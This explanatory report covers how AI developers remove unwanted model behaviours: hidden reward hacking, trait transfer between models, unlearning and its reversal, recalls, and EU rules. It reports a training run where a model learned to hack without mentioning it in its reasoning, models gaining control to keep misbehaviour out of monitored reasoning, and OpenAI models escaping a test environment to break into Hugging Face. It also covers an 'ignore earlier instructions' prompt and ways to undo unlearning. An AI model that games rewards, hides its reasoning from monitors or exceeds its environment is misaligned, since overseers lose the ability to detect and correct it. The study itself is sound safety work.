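Training can also make a behavior more common but harder to see. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Modern models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In this run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe this as an accident and use it to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

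The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the finished solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The word frequencies alone would have made the run look successful. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

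The combined effect is larger than any one of these figures. Suppose the model initially committed 100 hacks in a given number of tasks, and that hacks rose in proportion to the features that indicate them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacks the model didn't write about would have quadrupled, while those it did write about fell by only about a tenth. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

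Reinforcement learning can encourage hacking even without such a penalty, so the rise in hacks may have had other causes. The decline in how often the model mentioned its hacks is easier to attribute to the penalty. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google compares the run with a similar one in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning.

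Penalizing a behavior in training may make it harder to tell whether the training worked. If engineers use the model's written reasoning both to penalize cheating and to count it, the count will fall even if the model cheats as often as before. They need to score the finished work and keep the reasoning out of the reward, so that the reasoning remains of some use as evidence.

### How traits pass to the next model

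A provider that retires a faulty model may already have used it to help train the next one. Companies commonly collect answers from an existing model, keep the good ones and train a new model to imitate them. They also use models to compare or score answers. The old model's habits can enter the new model's training data this way, and a rollback doesn't change that data.

In the goblin case, this produced a loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model wrote more of them. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as training examples, and models trained on those examples mentioned goblins even more readily.

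A simplified calculation shows why OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data. Suppose half of a new model's examples come from the previous model, the rest contain no goblins, and the new model copies the rate in its examples. The rate would then halve with each generation. If a reward also triples the rate during training, it rises instead:

0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times the previous rate.

After three generations, goblins are about 3.4 times as common as at the start. If the provider then removes the reward but doesn't filter the data, the rate halves with each new model and takes two generations to fall below its starting level. Filtering the data can bring it down in one generation.

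Filtering works for goblins because the habit is visible in the text, but some traits may pass between models through data in which no reader could find them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes starts to favor cats too, and may answer with phrases such as "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller public model.

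It isn't clear how much this matters for large models in practice. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the type of adapter described above. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk to a provider that trains all of a new model's weights, but more to customers who fine-tune with adapters on another model's output. The paper's experiments used models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This also makes the explanation harder to check for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

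More general abilities can spread through training data as well. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can each increase a model's control over its written reasoning. A model with more control can more easily keep signs of misbehavior out of that text. A list of forbidden words would not filter out the training examples that teach this control, because each example may look normal on its own.

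The provider may not know that the old model has such a trait. Cheng points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it had very strong control over its reasoning, because the test for this didn't exist yet. By the time a new test reveals a trait, the model's answers may already be in its successors' training data.

Providers can prepare for this by recording which model wrote each training example, and under which prompt and reward. When they find a fault, they can drop or recheck everything the faulty model wrote, including examples in which the fault isn't visible. This may mean discarding a lot of good data. It also gets harder with each generation, because an example from a newer model may carry a fault that began several models earlier.

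## Does unlearning remove a behavior or only hide it?

Unlearning is meant to remove something specific from a trained model, such as a set of documents, a body of knowledge or a habit, without training a new model. Most published methods stop the model from giving the unwanted answers. But in many experiments a little further training brings those answers back, which suggests that whatever produced them was still in the weights.

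### What the word promises

In the strict sense, unlearning starts from a list of training data. Let D be all the data the model learned from, F the part it should forget, and R the rest. Training on R alone would produce a model that never saw F. Training involves chance, so repeating it gives a slightly different model each time, and the definition therefore compares distributions of models:

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of Train(R).

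This is exact unlearning, and it is rare in large models. Most research aims instead for an approximate version, in which the distance between the two distributions is at most a small tolerance τ. Researchers can measure this distance in the models' weights or in their behavior, but always relative to the retrained model.

In the looser sense, unlearning is any change that stops a model from producing certain content. *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, sorts these changes by what they do: make certain outputs less likely, scramble the model's internal activity, replace one fact with another, train the model to refuse, or control its output from outside. It argues that these goals need other names because they depend on a policy rather than a dataset. For example, if a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it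 may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, because the training data can't settle that.

The two senses differ most clearly when data has taught the model a general skill. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's solutions to math problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. A model that refuses to answer those problems passes a test that uses them, but it may still be better at math because it was trained on the solutions. A model retrained without them would lose that advantage. The strict sense can also require less forgetting than the looser one. If a fact also appears elsewhere in the training data, the retrained model will still learn it, so the unlearned model should keep it. ToolDelete removed too much by this standard, because it left the model with less skill at using the deleted tools than retraining did.

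*Position* also gives three arguments for using "unlearning" more loosely. Often it is enough that users can't get the content. Retraining a leading model just to have a reference costs too much. The retrained model may also not be what people want, since it may make up answers about whatever it no longer knows. *Position* accepts these as good reasons to pursue other goals, but not to call them unlearning. As a compromise, it accepts keeping the word with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided each comes with a stated guarantee.

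The strict definition of unlearning fits only some cases of withdrawing a behavior. OpenAI's goblins came largely from a reward signal, which can't be included in a list of documents to forget. The closest equivalent is a model trained without that reward. The definition is still useful because meeting it means the model behaves as it would have if the cause had never been there, which a drop in unwanted answers doesn't show.

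### How the main methods work

Most methods train the finished model a little further on two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain. In their survey, Xu and colleagues give a general formula for what this training tries to minimize:

J(θ) = λ₁ L_forget(θ) + λ₂ L_retain(θ) + γ Ω(θ, θ₀).

Here θ stands for the model's current weights and θ₀ for its original weights. L_forget is low when the model has lost the chosen material, and L_retain is low when it still does well on the rest. The optional term Ω penalizes large changes to the weights. The numbers λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the balance among these terms. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

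Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Normally, training makes each text in the data more probable. Gradient ascent makes the texts in the forget set less probable by minimizing

L_forget = average of log π(x),

where π(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can wreck its other abilities. A common variant, gradient difference, adds the retain term to limit the damage.

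Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less as it succeeds. It compares π(x) with the probability that the original model gave to the same text, π₀(x):

L_forget = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x))),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the push weakens. If r is the ratio π(x)/π₀(x), the push on each text equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

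2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r = 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. With β = 1, the multiplier falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, once the text is a tenth as probable as before, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. By then, training has almost stopped lowering the text's probability.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, written h(t) for token t. RMU picks a random direction u and a scale c, and trains the model to minimize

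L_forget = average of Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²,

with the sum running over the tokens of each text in the forget set. The hidden states for this material move toward a meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The retain term keeps the hidden states for other text close to their original values.

An experiment by Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, suggests why changing only the output may not be enough. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented authors and another copy without the facts being tested. They then copied a single hidden state from the first model into the second, which finished the computation. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, probably because many of them are ordinary words. With the copied state, it predicted all of them. The answer was therefore complete in a middle layer, and the later layers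 only converted it into output, so weakening that conversion leaves the answer in place. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between inputs, whereas RMU applies its change at one fixed layer.

All these methods take little compute because they use so little data. Standard methods need labels for less than 0.01% of the original training data, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so an unlearning run on 55 million tokens would take about 0.01% of the compute needed to train the same model on 550 billion.

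### What the early benchmarks measured

Three benchmarks shaped the field from 2024 on. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a model has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. No model knows these authors beforehand, so researchers can make a proper reference by fine-tuning a copy on only the remaining authors. MUSE uses six criteria and also includes a retrained reference, but it judges memorization by how much the model's answers overlap with the original text. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model succeeds when its score falls toward 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, so *Position* classes it as a measure of suppression.

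TOFU's original score, forget quality, is close to the strict definition. It is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, so a value near zero means the test detects a difference between them. Kim and colleagues found that NPO scored 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B when the model had to forget 1% of the authors, but 0.00 at 10%. RMU fell from 0.54 to 0.04, and their own method, which chooses a layer for each input, fell from 0.97 to 0.72. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, which can detect smaller differences with the 400 questions used at 10% than with the 40 used at 1%.

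Some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count missing answers as success. A model trained to refuse every question about TOFU's fictional authors would score very well on this test.

### What a little training brings back

Researchers usually check for suppression by relearning, which means briefly training the unlearned model to see what returns. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this with Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, after using gradient ascent to process 100 requests to forget, one after another. Unlearning reduced the model's accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the material to forget and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the material to retain, so the method appeared to have ruined the whole model. But brief fine-tuning on the forgotten material restored accuracy to 80.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

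With a learning rate six times as high, both scores fell to zero, and relearning raised them to only about 2%. The model had permanently lost the chosen material, but it had lost everything else as well. A provider wants the model to permanently lose only the chosen material. Xu, Yue and colleagues did not see this in their main experiments, where relearning as little as a tenth of the forgotten material could restore the rest.

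They came closer with a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. They call this result only "seemingly irreversible". Accuracy on the retained material also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Relearning works fastest when it uses the forgotten material itself, but this test did not try that.

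Fine-tuning on the forgotten material teaches it again, so some of the recovery in these tests may be new learning. A better test is to split the facts into two largely unrelated groups, unlearn both, retrain the model on the first and test it on the second. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Unlearning with RMU cut the model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%. Retraining on the first group raised accuracy on the second to 54.6%, recovering about 90% of the loss even though the retraining did not include those answers.

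Accuracy on forgotten material can also recover because relearning repairs a damaged model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), unlearning by gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B with a general accuracy of 26%. Relearning raised this to 55%, so the 17 points regained on the forgotten material came partly from the general repair. After unlearning with RMU, the same model regained 28 points, starting from near chance. On several models, accuracy recovered most after the methods that had looked best before relearning.

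A good score before relearning is therefore weak evidence of removal. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that almost eliminated leaks on TOFU, where a judge model gave it a leakage score of 0.01, compared with 1.23 for NPO. But fine-tuning the model once on the forgotten questions still weakened the unlearning.

Whether forgotten knowledge returns also depends on how strong the relearning is. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge returns with every method after enough passes through the data, though at different speeds. After ten passes over forgotten and retained text, the recovery score was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for a newer method called FRP. But with a different training algorithm, nothing returned for any method, so a model can pass a relearning test because the test is weak.

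### Harmless data that restores forgotten answers

A customer can accidentally undo unlearning by fine-tuning on data that contains none of the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery. Under these conditions, text on the forgotten topic lost most of its advantage over unrelated text in restoring the material. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. Earlier research had concluded that the danger comes from data on the same topic, but it had trained longer on some datasets than on others.

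They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To test this, they made a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights forget ten of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The first contained other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same form as the forgotten questions. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first dataset brought back none of the forgotten names, however long it lasted, while fine-tuning on the second brought names back after a few steps.

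The names could be recovered because the model had mainly unlearned the words that introduce them. A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. All the answers share this opening, so the unlearning training suppressed it much more than the names. Fine-tuning on other questions of the same form restored the opening, and the names came back with it.

This is awkward for a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models. The provider can screen their data for a forbidden topic, but it cannot reasonably reject harmless questions because of their phrasing.

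A simple remedy worked on TOFU. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased questions, no names came back. The model also forgot sooner, so unlearning did less damage to everything else. Its average score on the authors it should remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rephrasing. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, though, so rephrasing may help less with ordinary documents.

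### Lower precision, repeated sampling and prompts

Forgotten material can also return without any training. Providers often use quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, and unlearning changed one from 0.52 to 0.54, both versions become 0.5 and the change disappears. Unlearning is vulnerable to this rounding because it has to keep its changes small to preserve the model's other abilities. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes quantization among its recovery tests for this reason. A provider that tests an unlearned model at full precision and then serves a quantized copy may be serving something close to the original model.

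Larger changes to a model's weights should survive the rounding that quantization involves. Consistent with this, Xu, Yue and colleagues could not restore their collapsed models through quantization, although further training restored some of them. Kim and colleagues report that their method also withstands quantization.

Many tests check only the model's most probable answer, but a deployed model usually picks its words partly at random. In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), sampling many answers exposed more supposedly forgotten answers than asking once for nearly every method tested, though the increase varied widely. A model that gives the forgotten answer once in 1,000 responses on average has about a 63% chance of giving it at least once in the first 1,000, and a popular service produces that many responses very quickly.

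Unlearning is harder for users to undo than an instruction in the prompt. *DUET* (2026) compares the two on questions about Harry Potter, scoring how much of the correct answer a model gave. The original model scored 40.0. An instruction placed before the question lowered this to 4.5, but the score rose to 37.6 when the user told the model to ignore earlier instructions. The researchers then trained the model to respond as if the instruction were always there. This version scored 6.0 normally and 7.3 when told to ignore earlier instructions. It had learned to refuse, which is suppression by the strict standard, but users could no longer undo the suppression with that request.

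### Methods built to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. A model's hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The few large ones, which they call dominant components, carry patterns that many texts share. The small ones, the minor components, carry more of what is specific to each text. Ordinary unlearning mostly moves the hidden states along the dominant components, and relearning moves them back. Using a simplified model of training, they estimate how much of the change along direction k relearning reverses:

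recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the amount of variation along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c σ² T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variation, the same training reverses only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the hidden states before computing the loss, so training acts on the rest. They combined it with two other methods. MLP Breaking pushes the output of some layers away from its original direction, and CIR filters dominant components out of each change to the weights. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

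| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The full combination comes close to what a provider would want. After relearning, the model scores less than 7 points above chance, and it has lost almost no general knowledge. On the biology questions, its score after relearning was even closer to chance, at 26.4%. Most of the improvement in the last rows comes from CIR, while MCU by itself lowered RMU's score after relearning by less than a point. The full combination also helped on two other models of similar size. These tests limit how long the relearning lasts,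 and they don't cover quantization or clever prompts.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports similar progress from adding a further stage of training after unlearning. With this stage, Llama-3.2-3B regained less of what it had unlearned when it was retrained on either the forgotten material or ordinary instructions, including when the retraining could change every weight.

### Starting again from fresh weights

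A model can still hold material it was trained to forget, even when its answers match those of a model retrained without that material. Lee and colleagues showed this with small models of 100 million weights each. They trained one model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English only. They then trained the first to match the reference's output probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. Judged by its output, the first model had forgotten Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the reference did.

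A third model, also trained to match the reference but starting from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Both trained models had learned to imitate the same outputs, so the first one must have learned Korean faster because of what was still in its weights. This is a problem for approximate definitions of unlearning that measure distance only by behavior, because the first model would meet them even though the cause of the behavior was still there.

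The result also suggests a method. A provider can unlearn the material in the ordinary way, then train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. Such imitation is called distillation. The fresh model picks up what the old one does but not what it is suppressing. Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N,

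where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 nothing of the old weights remains. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the damage.

At its strongest, this method made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. That is a modest reduction for a company with a very large model. The bigger advantage may be that only 0.01% of the training data needs labels, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

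Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On the WMDP questions, with a model of about 2 billion weights, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think this is because they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original data contained. Many companies already distill large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. For them, unlearning the material first would add little expense, but it would protect only the smaller model.

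### Filtering the data before training

The most durable results come from models that never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some of them on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The filter first searches for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps the documents that contain too few of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier then decides which of the remaining documents to drop. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops all the remaining documents.

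Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 processors. The filtered models scored low on the biology questions and showed no loss of other abilities. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. By comparison, a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo protections that developers add after training.

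A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Adding a method that disrupts the model's internal activity, somewhat as RMU does, helped with this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieved documents.

Filtering also works better for dangerous biology, which has a recognizable vocabulary, than for flattery, which can appear in text on any subject and can also come from reward signals that a document filter doesn't affect. Most importantly, the developer has to know what to filter before training starts. For a model already in service, filtering means training a replacement, with the months of delay that kept the goblins in GPT-5.5.

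### Unlearning as a remedy in service

In the incidents described earlier, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic used remedies other than unlearning, such as rollbacks, prompt edits and cleaner training data. Each company could address a cause outside the model's weights or switch to another model, so it had little reason to try unlearning.

The research also offers providers little guidance for such cases. The experiments described here used models with at most 14 billion weights, and most tested facts or subject knowledge. Researchers can check whether a model has forgotten an author's name by asking it a list of questions, but nobody can list everything a model would have to forget to stop flattering people.

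Unlearning is more promising when the provider can specify the material to remove, such as a person's private details, and has no earlier version of the model without it. Even a method that further training can reverse may then be worth using if the provider keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, because users can't retrain the model. The provider can still undo the unlearning by accident when it trains an update or compresses the model to save money, so it has to repeat the recovery tests after each such change.

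## Which copies are out of the provider's reach, and what can regulators order?

When a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can replace it once and every user gets the new version. The provider has less control over copies on other people's phones, cars and computers, and none over models that others have trained on the model's answers. A regulator can order the provider to withdraw a model, but that doesn't help it reach copies it no longer controls.

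### From the provider's servers to other people's models

| Where the copy is | What the provider can still do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own servers, including pinned versions | Change it, replace it or turn it off | Notice periods it has promised customers |
| A phone or car | Send an update, or turn off a feature from a server | The device has to connect, and the owner may have to accept the update |
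| Someone else's computer, as open weights | Take down its own download page and publish a better version | It can't make anyone delete the old files |
| A model that others trained on the original's answers | Stop supplying more answers | It can't change that model and may not know it exists |

Some phone apps include a small model that runs on the phone. If a fix comes with a new version of the app, it spreads only as fast as people update. If they updated at the same pace as users of Meta's largest Android app, the fix would still be missing from 10% of phones after seven months, and from 1% after more than two and a half years. A developer can act faster by having the app check a setting on a server before it runs the model, but a phone that stays offline keeps the old setting.

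Waymo owns its taxis, so it can update them or keep them off freeways without asking anyone, but private car owners have more say over their cars. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US and sent them an update over the internet to improve how Autopilot, its driver assistance software, checks that drivers are paying attention. A few months later, NHTSA noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Counting the cars that had received the update would have overstated how many were using the whole fix.

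### Open weights

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model whose weights anyone could download. They withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had removed its own files from both sites, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*.

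Other companies were also running the model by then. *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post by the hosting company OctoAI, describes how Microsoft withdrew the model almost as soon as OctoAI had put it into service. OctoAI still invited readers of the post to try the model. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for remaining copies of WizardLM 2 by name could have missed OctoAI's copy.

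OctoAI planned to keep updating the service under that name with the best fine-tunes of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. WizardLM 2 was one of these fine-tunes. If Mistral had found a fault in Mixtral's weights, it would have had to trace every fine-tune built on them and persuade each owner to start again from a corrected model.

Microsoft had skipped a test, not found a particular fault, so the case doesn't show that the copies did any harm. It does show how little time a recall has. Suppose 500 people download a model before its developer withdraws it, and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is

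0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%,

and a single surviving copy is enough for the model to spread again.

The developer can't add a filter or a prompt line to those copies either, so it has to deal with unwanted behavior before it publishes the weights, for example by filtering the training data.

### Models trained on another model's answers

A model's behavior can also outlast it in models that other people train on its answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, and published the examples. OpenAI retired its model in January 2024, but this did not affect Alpaca or anyone who had the examples.

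How much of a fault passes on this way depends on the examples. A habit of mentioning goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next partly through training on model-written answers, and the same could happen between companies. A fault that appears only in rare situations might not appear in the examples. The original provider can rarely check whether a fault was passed on, because it doesn't know which answers the other developer kept. It can close an account that seems to be collecting answers for training, but it can't delete the answers already collected.

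### Behavior that returns through the web

Grok's failure of July 8, 2025 resurfaced within a week through web search, which xAI's repairs had not covered. The company had deleted the old instructions from the bot's prompt and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. But Grok 4 has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison.

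The text that caused the problem was on other people's web pages and reached the model as a search result. Retraining the model or restoring an older prompt would not have changed those pages.

xAI responded with another line in the prompt. It told Grok that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" on questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and that it should avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked", presumably because a user could otherwise have told Grok to search anyway.

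This instruction suppresses the behavior in Grok but leaves the meme online. If xAI removes the instruction or Grok fails to follow it, Grok can find the meme again. Other companies' chatbots can find it too, and a developer who collects web pages for training may include it. The instruction also bars Grok from looking for news reports, which are probably the best source when someone asks it what went wrong in July 2025.

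The more attention a failure gets, the more pages people can find that repeat the offending output. These include the provider's explanation of the incident, if it quotes that output.

### What EU regulators can order

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online, defines withdrawing a system narrowly, as keeping it from being made available on the market. Customers who already have the system may still be able to use it. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider can therefore carry out a recall by turning the system off, without removing the cause of the behavior.

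Both definitions cover any measure "aiming to" achieve these results, so a developer that asked everyone to delete an open model might have carried out a recall even if most people ignored the request.

Regulators have different powers over models and over the products built on them. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind ChatGPT or Claude, to restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about the model. The article sets no deadline for any of these measures. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, may hold talks with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

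The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On September 11, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

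A recall on these grounds would probably take much longer than its technical steps. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code for these models had called for a safety unit of 100, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

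Regulators also can't act on an incident until they hear about it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

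The rules for products are more detailed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 put the AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the law. In that ruling, it orders the company to comply within "a reasonable period".

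If a company doesn't comply, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. A company that takes in €100 million a day could owe €5 million for each day of delay. But the procedure can start slowly. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a product, it has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.

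For other products, national authorities can set a firmer deadline. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority evaluates a system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, or sooner if other product law requires it. The evaluation has no deadline. If the company doesn't act, the authority restricts the system in its own country, and other countries and the Commission have three months to object. The amendment gives the AI Office the powers of a national authority, so the limit of 15 working days may also apply to its orders.

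Many member states were slow to prepare for this role. By March 2026, only eight had reportedly told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 20* will impose a stricter duty. If providers of high-risk systems have reason to think that a system breaks the rules, they must "immediately" correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, without waiting for an order. The amendment postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

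Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage repairs, because a major redesign would end the exemption.

Since December 2, 2026, a new rule has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. A system breaks the ban if producing such images is its purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that people observe or report. A provider in xAI's position with Grok's image tools in January 2026 could therefore comply by using a good enough filter, even if the underlying model could still make the images.

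### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Most of the fixed deadlines set when a company has to tell the authorities about an incident, but not when it has to stop the behavior.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares it with laws elsewhere. A company that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. For less severe incidents it has up to 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after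 that. If it doesn't know everything at first, it can report what it knows and note what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) doesn't limit how long a company may take to resolve an incident. Under its definition, an incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Suppose a company blocks a dangerous behavior with a filter on day 3 and releases a retrained model on day 200. If the filter reduces the risk enough, the incident could count as resolved on day 3, and the final report would be due by day 63. If only the retrained model reduces the risk enough, the report would be due by day 260. The company meets its deadlines either way, so nobody can tell whether the cause is gone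 unless the reports state what the company did.

The code's definition of monitoring also fits open weights poorly. It covers the time from a model's release until the provider stops making the model available. If a provider withdraws an open model, monitoring could end while other people are still using their copies.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and other critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues describe both laws as focused on transparency. Both require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but the reporting deadlines don't limit how long a faulty model can stay in service.

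| Rule | When the company has to report | When it has to stop or correct the behavior | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
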